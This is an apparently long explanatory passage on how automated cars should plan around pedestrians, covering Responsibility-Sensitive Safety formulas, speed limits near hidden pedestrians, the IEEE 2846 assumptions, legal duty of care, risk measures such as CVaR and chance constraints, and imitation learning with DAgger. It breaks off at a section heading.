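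RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It rests on five informal rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should give way even when in the right, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident that she can avoid without causing another. For a car following another, the minimum safe gap is

rear speed × response time + ½ × acceleration × response time² + (rear speed + acceleration × response time)² ÷ (2 × rear braking) − front speed² ÷ (2 × front braking).

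If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The formula assumes a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as the rules consider possible, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake in this way until the gap is safe again.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. At 50 km/h, these values require a gap of about 18 metres. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the figure that IEEE reports from German rules for automated vehicles, the gap would grow to 21 metres. If there were no limit on its braking and it could stop instantly, the gap would be 30 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that larger values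 cover more of what happens on the road but make driving more defensive, and they want regulators to choose the values.

Hasuo describes these assumptions as contracts. Each road user must keep to certain limits and may assume that everyone else will too. If they all do, RSS guarantees, as a mathematical theorem, that nobody collides. The car is not blamed for events outside the contract, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that strikes the vehicle ahead and stops it suddenly.

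For pedestrians, the contract depends on the type of road. In a typical residential street they have priority, and RSS allows for a standing person to set off in any direction, but it assumes that she will react within half a second and stop. If she accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², she travels 25 centimetres before reacting and another 25 while stopping, so cars only have to stay 50 centimetres away from her. A car passing 1 metre away could therefore drive at 50 km/h. Worst-case planning limited the same car to 5 km/h because it did not assume that she would stop.

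Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give more room to someone who is already running. They say a car should not enter the route of a pedestrian running at 10 km/h within about 15 metres of her, whereas their calculation for the standing person gives only about 5 metres.

Cars have priority on roads where the pavement separates people from traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it common sense that drivers there need not worry about someone suddenly running into the road from the pavement. They apply the same reasoning to a pedestrian waiting at a red light. The car must brake if she walks out while it is still a safe distance away, but it is not responsible for hitting her if she walks out too late for that. It may therefore approach at normal speed, and nobody has to estimate how often people at the kerb step out.

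The duty to avoid accidents softens this rule only after another road user breaks the contract. The car must then brake or swerve if it can do so without endangering anyone else, but it does not have to slow down in advance. Suppose a person enters the path of a car 15 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h, it will hit her at about 29 km/h even if it does everything the duty requires. From 30 km/h, it would stop after 8.5 metres.

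### A child behind a parked car

An occlusion, an object that hides part of the scene, makes the worst case much worse because the planner has to allow for people who may not be there. A child can run out from behind a parked car, as one did before a 2026 collision in Santa Monica, and a fully cautious planner would have to plan for a child behind every parked car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as too defensive. They define certain situations as unreasonable and let the car assume that these will not occur. For hidden road users, they mainly limit the speed at which the car must assume someone could be moving. The car allows for somebody behind every obstacle, but only somebody moving within that limit. One of their examples is a child behind a parked car, and they conclude that the car may assume a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it. They do not say what the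 speed limit for a hidden child should be.

A 2018 Mobileye document, which Graubohm and colleagues discuss, is stricter. Under its rules, a car that hits a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle escapes responsibility only if it stops accelerating as soon as she becomes visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than hers. A car that brakes steadily until impact averages at least half its initial speed. If a child walks out at 5 km/h, the car must therefore have been travelling at less than 10 km/h, even with an instant reaction. Yet the same document considers how slowly a car would have to pass parked cars if it assumed the fastest possible runner, and dismisses the resulting speed, below 1 m/s, as too defensive. Graubohm and colleagues find these positions contradictory.

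Under the condition on average speed, if the child runs at 10 km/h, the car could have been travelling at almost 20 km/h and still not be responsible. This is odd because a faster child leaves the driver less time to brake. A rule meant to limit injuries would require a lower speed in streets where children are likely to run.

Graubohm and colleagues wanted to know how a car would drive if it took hidden pedestrians seriously without assuming the extreme. They derived a speed limit that falls as the car approaches the place where somebody could emerge:

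speed limit = √((reaction time × braking)² + 2 × braking × distance) − reaction time × braking.

The speed limit is 39 km/h at a distance of 20 metres, 24 km/h at 10 metres and 3 km/h at 1 metre, assuming braking of 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 second, which includes the time the car takes to act on a command. The limit stops applying once a person walking at 1.6 m/s could no longer get in front of the car, or once the sensors show that nobody is there.

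In a simulated street with a limit of 50 km/h, the car had to start slowing about 20 metres before a large parked camper van that it would pass at a distance of 1 metre. For a short stretch its speed limit fell below 1 m/s. The researchers then had a car squeeze past three camper vans with about 33 centimetres to spare, in a street with a limit of 30 km/h:

| Assumptions about hidden pedestrians | Average speed while passing | Lowest speed limit | Travel time |
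|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 km/h | – | 16.8 s |
| Walking pace, ordinary reaction and braking | 10 km/h | 1.7 km/h | 29.1 s |
| Sprinting pedestrian, slow reaction, black ice | 1.9 km/h | 0.02 km/h | 76.0 s |

Graubohm and colleagues conclude that even the moderate assumptions would slow traffic unacceptably. The time lost is a weaker argument for this than the harsh braking at every van and the queue of cars behind. The extra 12 seconds are worth about 10 cents. If a child running out would lead to 1 million dollars of harm at 30 km/h, and the slower car would avoid it, the delay would be worthwhile once children ran out more than about once in 10 million such trips. The researchers also deliberately chose a difficult case. Roof sensors can see over the bonnets of smaller parked cars, and sensors at the car's front corners can see past an obstacle sooner.

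The moderate assumptions did not make the street safe either. Children can run at twice walking pace, and they can jump out of a parked car as well as from behind one. In winter a car may manage less than 1 m/s² of braking. Graubohm and colleagues suggest changing the street so that nobody can step out right next to moving traffic, or accepting some of these collisions after a public debate. They think developers should not make this decision alone.

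### Blame and risk

Their broader objection to RSS is that it mainly serves to rule out responsibility, whereas a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose two fleets follow the rules perfectly and are never to blame, but people step into traffic a thousand times more often where one of them operates. That fleet will still hit about a thousand times as many people as the other.

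The developers of RSS say their goal is a car that never causes an accident, not one that is never in an accident. Hasuo likewise does not expect RSS to eliminate accidents, since human drivers will break the rules. He sees the clear boundary of liability as a benefit in itself, because manufacturers hesitate to sell automated cars when they cannot tell what they will have to pay for. This clarity helps manufacturers but gives pedestrians no protection.

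A better defence is that the parameters are adjustable. In principle, a regulator could answer the objection by setting the assumed speed of hidden pedestrians high enough to bring deaths below any chosen target. But to pick the right speed, the regulator would need to know how often people exceed it, and Graubohm and colleagues point out that measuring the remaining risk requires data on how often pedestrians emerge from occlusions. The regulator would therefore have to estimate beforehand the rare probability that the rule saves the car from estimating on the road.

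The objection is also much more serious for pedestrians than for cars. A front car that brakes harder than 10 m/s² is close to the limits of its tyres, so ruling this out excludes very little. When RSS rules out a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, it excludes something anyone can easily do, and the only evidence that this seldom happens is how people have behaved so far.

European rules have a similar weakness. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles, as Graubohm and colleagues describe it, a car must avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the time to collision is above a minimum. This minimum rises with the car's speed, so the faster a car is going, the more collisions it is excused from avoiding. If a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible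 in some cases, since the pedestrian may appear arbitrarily close to the car. The regulation also calls for cars to minimise risk around hidden road users but does not specify how.

### The pedestrian in IEEE 2846

The working group for the IEEE 2846 standard asked whether drivers expect a pedestrian to "jump laterally into the road". The standard is meant to settle which assumptions every developer must make. It covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For each of several driving scenarios, it lists which properties of other road users' movement a safety model must assume limits for. When a car drives alongside a pedestrian, these are her sideways speed and acceleration and her response time. When she is crossing, they include her speed and how quickly she can change direction.

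The standard gives the limits as symbols without values. A developer has to assume some maximum sideways speed for the pedestrian, but can choose 0.2 m/s or 4 m/s. A pedestrian 1 metre from the car's path would reach it in 5 seconds at the lower speed and in a quarter of a second at the higher one. The choice therefore determines whether the car drives past at 50 km/h or cannot pass at all.

The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" does not settle the choice. Read literally, it makes foreseeability depend on how much data a developer has. No single driver could measure a step-out rate of 1 in 100 million passes, but the operator of a large fleet could within a year, and the step-out would then qualify as reasonably foreseeable. Presumably the committee did not mean that every car must crawl past every kerb once fleets become large enough, so "reasonably" must imply a judgement about acceptable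 risk that the definition does not spell out.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, filled in the values using almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. A program searched the recordings for four scenarios based on the standard and took the highest value in each as the limit. For pedestrians alongside a car, the maximum sideways speed in 4,416 cases was 0.22 m/s. At that speed, a person would need 4.5 seconds to cover a metre, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 63 metres, so a planner that relied on this limit would have no reason to slow down.

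The limit is so low largely because the researchers defined the scenario to cover only pedestrians whose path is not expected to meet the car's. A person who starts to cross belongs to a different scenario with its own limits. The figure of 0.22 m/s therefore describes people who stayed out of the road, and applying it to somebody at the kerb means assuming that she will stay out of it too.

Setting the limit at the highest observed value also allows frequent exceptions. If the cases were independent and the future resembled the past, the next pedestrian would have a 1 in 4,417 chance of exceeding the highest of 4,416 observations. Across the fleet's 10 million passes a day, that would happen about 2,300 times. Most of these people would drift towards the road only a little faster than the limit, but the limit doesn't show how much faster.

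IEEE (2025) has since published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, that gives developers methods for finding reasonably foreseeable values in a given context, updating them as a situation develops and checking them against a safety target. IEEE's working group says that complying with the companion document does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, and it says the same of the original standard. The original standard also leaves out errors of perception and prediction, so a car that follows it can still mistake a person who is about to cross for one who is waiting.

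An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds further scenarios and road users. In a status report, IEEE (2026) dated the amendment to May 2026 and noted that an approved draft was already on sale, with the formal version due that summer. The group also invited proposals for new projects at a July workshop. More scenarios would be useful because the hidden road users in the group's 2022 overview appear at intersections, while a child can run out from between parked cars anywhere along a street.

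### What the law lets drivers assume

Courts faced this problem long before there were automated cars. Germany, like Austria, has a principle of trust that lets drivers rely on others to obey the traffic rules. As Graubohm and colleagues summarise it, a driver in Germany does not have to expect an adult on the pavement to run into the road without warning, unless that person shows clear signs of impaired judgement. Germany's road traffic regulations also require drivers to rule out any danger to children, elderly people and people who need help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. German courts apply this stricter duty where the driver can see such a person or has a specific reason to expect one. Similarly, Austria's Supreme Court did not require drivers to expect a child behind every hedge.

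The principle of trust uses different assumptions for different people, and a driver can usually tell at a glance which assumption applies. This takes less time than crawling past everyone and is safer than trusting everyone. For a machine, it works only as well as the machine recognises children. Suppose 5% of the people at the kerb are children, 1 child in 10,000 runs out, and the car's cameras mistake 1% of children for adults. The chance that someone the car takes for an adult is actually a child who will run out is then about 1 in 19 million. That is five times the break-even probability, even without counting adults who step out.

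English common law has no separate principle of trust, and courts ask what a reasonable driver would have done. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, a House of Lords case reported in 1949, a bus hit a woman who had walked out from behind a stationary taxi while the lights were against her. Lord Uthwatt said that drivers need not anticipate every kind of folly, but may not ignore the kinds that experience shows to be common. This is close to IEEE's notion of a measurable rate, but a court judges what was common on one particular street after the accident, while an engineer has to decide in advance for all streets.

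Newer rules for automated vehicles compare the machine with a good driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, models a competent and careful driver for cases where another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising the danger. The person 1 metre from the car's path is in front of it after 0.67 seconds, so a careful driver could avoid hitting her only by already driving slowly enough when she stepped out.

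Judging a machine against careful drivers also carries over their assumptions about pedestrians. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually slow to a crawl beside parked cars in case a child is behind one. A machine that only had to do as well as they do could drive past at the same speed, relying on the same assumption that people will stay at the kerb, and hit a child who stepped out. Graubohm and colleagues also note that a human driver answers for her own speed after an accident, while a developer has to answer for a speed set for an entire fleet before any accident has happened.

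## How the planner weighs a small chance of great harm

Setting one speed for a whole fleet means deciding how much delay a small chance of harm is worth. Engineers use several rules for this decision, and the rules can disagree even when everyone accepts the same probabilities and costs. Suppose a car is approaching a person at the kerb and has three options, with invented costs in dollars:

- Keeping speed costs nothing in delay. It leads to a collision with a probability of 1 in a million, and the collision costs 1,000,000.
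- Slowing costs 0.50 in delay. A collision is just as likely, but at the lower speed it costs only 10,000.
- Creeping costs 5 in delay and makes a collision impossible.

### Four rules for the same choice

The simplest rule picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = sum of P(outcome) × cost of the outcome.

A chance constraint caps the probability of the bad event instead. The planner discards every action that breaks the cap and picks the one with the least delay from the rest:

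P(collision) ≤ delta.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give a formula for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes:

CVaR = smallest value, over all z, of z + average of max(cost − z, 0) ÷ fraction.

The best z is the cost at which the worst fraction of outcomes begins. If the car keeps its speed, the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes begin at a cost of zero, because only one in a hundred of them is a collision. Their average cost is therefore 10,000 dollars.

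Distributional robustness drops the assumption that the engineer knows the probabilities. She specifies a set of plausible distributions, and the planner minimises

worst expected cost = largest expected cost under any distribution in the set.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that researchers turned to this approach because planning for the single worst outcome can be too conservative. In the table, the set contains every collision probability up to ten times the engineer's estimate. The row for the collision limit shows only the delay, because all three options stay within the limit.

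| Rule | Keep speed | Slow | Creep | Choice | Choice if collisions are 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 1 | 0.51 | 5 | Slow | Slow |
| Collision limit of 1 in 100,000, then least delay | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | Keep speed | Creep |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | Slow | Creep |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100.50 | 5 | Creep | Creep |
| Worst expected cost, up to ten times the estimate | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | Slow | Creep |

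Under the collision limit, the planner switches from full speed straight to creeping when collisions become 100 times as likely, because keeping speed and slowing both start to exceed the limit at that point. If the planner minimises expected cost instead, it chooses slowing until collisions are more than 450 times as likely.

CVaR over the worst tenth gives the same numbers as the robust rule. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) explain in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that CVaR is also the highest expected cost over a set of distributions called a risk envelope, like the one in Singh and colleagues' model of drivers. For the worst tenth, the envelope contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the engineer estimates.

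### Knowing the probability and the price

Expected cost accounts for everything in the example, so the result depends on the accuracy of the engineer's estimates. If either the probability of a collision or its cost is halved, keeping speed becomes half a cent cheaper than slowing. Overestimates matter much less here, because creeping becomes the cheapest option only if one of those two numbers is more than 450 times as high. Slowing may also encourage the pedestrian to cross, but it remains cheaper than keeping speed unless it makes a collision more than 50 times as likely.

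Some designers would rather not put a price on a death. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, describes a method that lets them rank requirements, for example by placing the avoidance of collisions above saving time. With a strict ranking, the car would always creep, because the smallest reduction in risk would outweigh any delay. The method therefore gives each requirement a threshold and counts only the risk above it:

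violation = max(risk − threshold, 0).

Suppose the designer measures risk by the expected harm from collisions, which is 1 dollar for keeping speed, 1 cent for slowing and nothing for creeping. With a threshold of 5 cents, slowing and creeping count as equally safe, and the car slows because that takes less time. It creeps if the threshold is half a cent and keeps its speed if the threshold is 2 dollars. The designer could measure harm by impact energy instead of money, but would still have to decide how much risk is too little to matter.

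Adding a penalty for variability to make an expected-cost planner more cautious can lead to absurd choices. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The second is never better and sometimes worse, but a planner that minimizes the average plus the variance chooses it because its lower variance brings its score to 3.44, against 3.75 for the first.

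### Choosing delta

A chance constraint rates keeping speed and slowing as equally dangerous, although a collision at full speed has 100 times the cost. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. They compare the two by value at risk, a measure closely related to a chance constraint. In this example, value at risk is the lowest cost that a controller exceeds at most 30% of the time. It is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second. The second therefore ranks better, because the measure does not depend on how large the cost is in the worst 20% of cases.

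The rule also does not reward making an action safer once it is within the limit. A car following the rule would not move over slightly to halve the risk, even if this delayed it by only a tenth of a second.

Data can show whether a car stays within a given delta, but people have to judge which delta is acceptable. He and colleagues cite a crash rate of 5 in 10 million per head of population, which half the respondents in a survey would accept for automated vehicles. The other half would presumably want a lower rate, and more crash statistics would not settle the disagreement. For robots that handle goods, He and colleagues cite a threshold of 1 failure in 10,000 items, which may be tolerable because a dropped parcel seldom hurts anyone.

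These limits also use different units, and a designer can make a limit sound strict by choosing a small unit. The table's limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each pass. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each pass 100 people a day could have 100 collisions a day without breaking it.

Some planners, like the one for Fisac and colleagues' drone, limit the risk only at each moment. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does so because directly enforcing a limit over the whole journey is intractable. If a planner checks ten times a second and allows a 1 in 100 million chance of a collision at each check, the allowed risk could add up to about 1 in 2,800 per hour of driving. Anyone setting delta therefore has to specify whether it applies to each moment or the whole journey.

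### How far into the tail to look

CVaR does account for severity, but the planner's choice depends on the fraction used. In the table's example, the planner creeps if the fraction is below about 1 in 450 and slows if it is larger. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) shows the same effect in route planning for a planetary rover, with the terrain held constant. A planner that minimised average cost chose a route that could turn out very costly. When it minimised CVaR over the worst 30% of outcomes, it first made a small detour to inspect an uncertain stretch. When it used the worst 20%, it chose a different route that could end in a long detour.

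Designers can also use CVaR as a limit. If a positive cost means the robot has come too close to someone, keeping CVaR over the worst 5% at or below zero guarantees that this happens at most 5% of the time. The limit is stricter than that guarantee suggests. When the cost follows a bell curve, the actual figure is about 2% by the formula that Wang, Kim and colleagues use.

A planner using CVaR can also reject a plan that it would accept whatever it learned next. Suppose it accepts a plan when the worst two-thirds of outcomes average at most 10 units of harm. The plan leads around a corner onto one of two equally likely streets. On the first, the harm is 20 with probability one-third and 0 otherwise, so the worst two-thirds of outcomes average 10. On the second, the harm is always 9. The planner would accept the plan after seeing either street. Before the corner, however, it rejects the plan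 because the worst two-thirds of outcomes across both streets average 11.75.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure step by step, working backwards from the end, which removes the contradiction. They acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret. The method can also be far more cautious than it looks. If the planner uses the worst tenth of outcomes at each of three steps, a disaster that requires a rare event at every step can receive 1,000 times its real weight.

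CVaR's more serious weakness at the kerb is that it relies on the engineer's own estimate of the probabilities. Suppose a human model puts the chance of a step-out at 1 in 10 trillion, as the noisily rational model does with a high beta. CVaR over the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes can raise this to 1 in a billion at most. With 5 million dollars of harm per step-out, that adds half a cent of cost, a tenth of what slowing cost in the original break-even example. A planner can therefore consider only the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes and still rely on the assumption that people stay out of traffic.

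### How wide to make the set of probabilities

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, address this weakness by combining CVaR with a set of distributions that fit the training data reasonably well. They give more weight to training examples that resemble the current situation. A distribution belongs to the set if

extra log loss compared with the best-fitting distribution ≤ ln(1 ÷ plausibility level) ÷ number of similar examples.

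If there were n similar passes and none ended in a collision, the condition reduces to

largest plausible probability ≈ ln(1 ÷ plausibility level) ÷ n.

With a plausibility level of 5%, the highest plausible probability of a collision after n similar passes without one is about 3 ÷ n, by the rule of three. A planner that used this probability with the costs in the table would creep until it had data from about 6,700 such passes. With more data it would only slow down, and after about 6 million passes it would keep its speed. On an unfamiliar street, few past passes count as similar, so the range of plausible probabilities is wide and the car drives cautiously.

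Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions in tests that included reinforcement learning and unfamiliar data, with little loss in average performance. But if the program treats the kerb outside the bar at closing time as similar to ordinary kerbs, the set will shrink outside the bar too, and the car will not slow down.

They also show why engineers should be careful about training the human model to minimise CVaR. In one of their examples, two outcomes have true probabilities of 80% and 20%, but the prediction that minimises the large losses is 61% and 39%. This protects against a severe penalty for overconfidence, but it nearly doubles the predicted chance of the rarer outcome. If the planner then gave extra weight to the tail, it would adjust for the same risk twice.

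### Averages and extra caution

One argument for using expected cost is that it treats the same risk alike in every situation. Creeping instead of slowing costs another $4.50 and averts one cent of expected harm. Spending that $4.50 on slowing at nine other similar kerbs would avert $8.91 of expected harm. A fleet that creeps past some people and keeps its speed past others therefore prevents less harm than it could for the same delay.

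Averages also predict a large fleet's outcomes well. If all 100,000 cars kept their speed, they would have about 3,650 collisions a year at the table's probability. If the collisions are independent, the worst 1 in 10,000 years would have only about 7% more collisions than average. A designer who applied CVaR to the fleet's yearly cost would therefore choose slowing, although applying it to a single pass with the same fraction leads to creeping.

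Majumdar and Pavone object that a passenger would hardly be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average. But expected cost includes the full cost assigned to the rare crash, so this is mainly an objection to setting that cost too low. They also argue that adjusting a cost function to make a robot cautious can easily produce irrational behaviour.

Model error is a stronger reason for extra caution, because an error in the model of human behavior affects every car at once, so the losses rise together and don't average out. An expected-cost planner can allow for this if the engineer assigns a probability to the model being wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the collision probability is 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1.1 in a million, so the planner slows down. It would have kept its speed if she had entered only the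 more likely value. A robust rule is useful when she can't say how likely the higher value is, though she must still decide which values are plausible.

A designer can account for the irreversibility of death by giving it a larger penalty, so this alone does not call for a different rule. Irreversibility also affects when the car should act. A car that has slowed can speed up again once the person turns away from the road, while a collision cannot be undone. A planner that minimises the expected penalty over a sequence of future observations already accounts for this advantage of slowing early, unlike one that treats the whole pass as a single decision.

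Consent is harder to include in an expected-cost calculation. Suppose 500 cars a day drive past somebody who waits at the same bus stop, and each car carries a 1 in 100 million risk that she steps out, the break-even risk in the original example. Over a year, the chance that she steps out in front of a car is about 1 in 550. A planner that minimizes expected cost accepts this risk because the passengers' saved time balances the expected harm to her, although she never agreed to the trade. A limit on the yearly risk to any one person would rule it out. This is a reason to combine expected cost with a chance constraint, but not a particular reason to use CVaR.

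### Penalties on barely possible events

If an event's assigned cost has no limit, a tiny probability of that event can decide every choice. Suppose an engineer worries that a car slowing or creeping past the kerb could make a tanker behind it crash and explode. She puts the cost at 10 billion dollars and the extra probability at 1 in a billion. This adds 10 dollars to the expected cost of slowing, so the planner keeps its speed past every pedestrian. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a case in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe him, he can promise enough to make handing it over look worthwhile.

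One reply is that the harm has a limit. If a pass could kill at most ten people, and each death is valued at 14.2 million dollars, the harm could not exceed 142 million dollars. An event rarer than about 1 in 280 million could then never justify a 50-cent delay on its own. This reply works for a car at the kerb, where an engineer can estimate how many people are within reach, but it is less convincing where nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be.

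A designer could also have the planner ignore every event below some minimum probability. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion per pass seems reasonable to ignore on a single pass, but a fleet that makes 3.65 billion passes a year would encounter it three or four times a year. The cutoff would therefore have to apply to an event's probability over the fleet's lifetime. It would also have to apply to the combined probability of similar events, or an engineer could get a danger ignored by dividing it into cases that each fall below the cutoff.

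A better reply is to ask for evidence that one action makes the catastrophe more likely than another does. An explosion might follow from slowing down or from keeping speed, for example if the car had to swerve when somebody stepped out. Unless the engineer has reason to think that slowing makes an explosion more likely, the two possibilities roughly cancel. The risk of hitting a pedestrian passes this test because people do step into traffic, and a slower car does less harm when it hits them.

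This problem affects CVaR and robust rules more than expected cost, because they give bad outcomes more weight. CVaR over the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes would raise the average cost of the imagined explosion from $10 to $100,000. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose aim was never to crash would never leave the garage. A chance constraint avoids the problem when the probability is well below the constraint's limit, but only because it ignores how bad the event would be.

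### Risk-sensitive driving in simulation

Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, compared versions of these rules in a situation much like the one at the kerb. A simulated pedestrian stands at the side of the road, then either runs or slowly walks across. The car has to slow down for the runner. But if it slows for the walker, she reaches its lane just as it arrives and it may not be able to stop, so it should speed up slightly and pass ahead of her.

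The planner drew sample predictions of the pedestrian's movement from a neural network and used them to score each possible path. Zhao and Soatto graded the resulting drives from 0 to 100, with a zero for an at-fault collision, too little progress or leaving the drivable area:

| Rule | Fast runner | Slow walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 59.2 | 100 | 79.6 |
| CVaR, medium setting | 68.3 | 100 | 84.1 |
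| Collisions in at most 10% of predictions | 71.3 | 100 | 85.6 |
| No collision in any prediction | 74.4 | 92.8 | 83.6 |
| Worst prediction | 91.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| Expected cost with added dangerous predictions | 74.2 | 100 | 87.1 |

Planning for the worst prediction did best with the runner and by far the worst with the walker. This supports the argument that exaggerating a danger can lead to dangerous driving. Zhao and Soatto's own method, in the last row, minimises expected cost, but eight of every ten predictions come from a version of the network that skews the pedestrian's predicted path towards the car. When all ten came from that version, the average score fell to 62.1.

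In these tests the pedestrian always crossed, so giving dangerous behaviour a high weight was bound to look better than it would at ordinary kerbs. On a standard set of driving scenes, the rules that Zhao and Soatto compared with their own all scored between 91 and 92. The scores combine safety with progress and comfort, so they do not show how often the car hit anyone.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, used reinforcement learning to train cars to cross a simulated junction without traffic lights, and reported failure rates and speeds separately. A standard policy trained on average reward ended in a collision or a traffic violation in 21.1% of runs and averaged 8.5 metres a second. The researchers' full system failed in 4.5% of runs and averaged 7.3 metres a second. In denser traffic with difficult left turns,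 the standard policy failed in 35.3% of runs and averaged 8.7 metres a second, while the full system failed in 7.9% and averaged 6.7.

The full system used CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes, together with a safety filter that corrects dangerous actions and becomes stricter when the policy is less certain. Comparing two versions without the filter is a better way to judge what CVaR contributed. The CVaR version failed in 10.1% of runs, compared with 15.2% for a group of standard networks, and drove at almost the same speed. But the two differ in more than their objective, because the CVaR version also predicts the whole range of possible rewards.

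When Li and colleagues used a filter with fixed strictness, the car got stuck in more than 80% of runs. In normal traffic it had no fewer violations than the full system, so the lost progress did not make it safer there.

The standard policy's high failure rate may also be due more to the rewards than to averaging. A car lost 50 points for a collision and gained 50 for reaching its destination. If only these two rewards are counted, trying to cross is better than never arriving as long as the chance of a collision is below 50%. A planner that maximised average reward with a realistic penalty for collisions would be far more careful.

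*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) provides some evidence that the reward matters in this way. Adding a measure of risk to the reward, without using CVaR, reduced the collision rate from 42.5% to 19.6% in lighter traffic and from 61.9% to 38.8% in denser traffic. The remaining rates would still be unacceptable on any road.

Several researchers now let the degree of caution vary with the situation. Wang, Kim and colleagues explain that a strict fixed CVaR level can make a robot in a crowd so cautious that it has no permissible move, while a looser one lets it make more progress but less safely. Their robot learns from experience which level to use. The designer no longer has to choose a single level, but the learned level depends on how the training reward trades progress against collisions.

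*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) describes a car that makes small moves to find out whether another driver is cooperative or aggressive, and adjusts its CVaR safety margin according to how certain its estimate is. Collision rates were 1.2% and 1.4% in two test settings, the lowest of the methods compared. This approach depends on the other person reacting to the car, so it would reveal little about a pedestrian looking at a phone.

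All these experiments concern dangers common enough to show up in ordinary simulation runs. But if a planner draws ten predictions for each plan from an accurate human model, a step-out with a probability of 1 in 100 million will appear only about once in 10 million plans. In nearly all the others, the person will stay at the kerb in every prediction, so no rule in the table will favour slowing down.

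## Adding rare events to the training data

Engineers can add dangerous events that are missing from ordinary driving data by altering recordings or simulating traffic. They can then train a policy on what to do after something has gone wrong. But the engineers also decide how often things go wrong in the new data, and a model that learns rates from those data will learn the rates they chose.

### How small errors grow

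A policy trained by imitation can fail in situations its data doesn't cover, even when every pedestrian stays put. Suppose the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb. If the recorded drivers never came that close, the data contain no example of steering back, and the policy's next action may take the car closer still. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) that collecting more human driving data does not by itself remove this weakness.

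To see how the errors add up, suppose the policy makes a mistake with a small probability e at each decision in a familiar situation. After a mistake it is in unfamiliar territory and gets every later decision wrong too. A mistake at the first of T decisions spoils all T of them, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on:

expected wrong decisions ≈ e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ e × T² ÷ 2.

With ten decisions a second and an e of 1 in 10,000, the policy makes on average half a wrong decision in a 10-second drive and almost 50 in a 100-second drive. Ross and Bagnell proved that the number of extra wrong decisions an imitator makes can grow with the square of the task's length. If the policy recovered from each mistake within ten decisions, it would make only about one wrong decision in the longer drive, and the total would grow in proportion to the length.

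Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for learning such recoveries, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). An engineer first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it drive. An expert then states what she would have done in each situation the policy got into. The engineer adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats the cycle. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains that the expert and the policy can share control while collecting the data. The expert's share shrinks over the rounds, so the data come increasingly from situations the policy creates. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

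Errors also build up in a model that predicts a pedestrian's path step by step, because each predicted position is the starting point for the next. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an extension of DAgger that reduces this problem by adding training data based on the model's own multi-step predictions.

DAgger corrects for the car's own mistakes, but it does little about rare behaviour by other people. A policy that drifts will produce plenty of examples of drifting within hours, but it won't encounter a pedestrian stepping into traffic any sooner than a human driver would, because the pedestrian decides when that happens. The method also requires a half-trained policy to drive, which is a good reason to use a simulator.

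### Altered recordings and simple rewards

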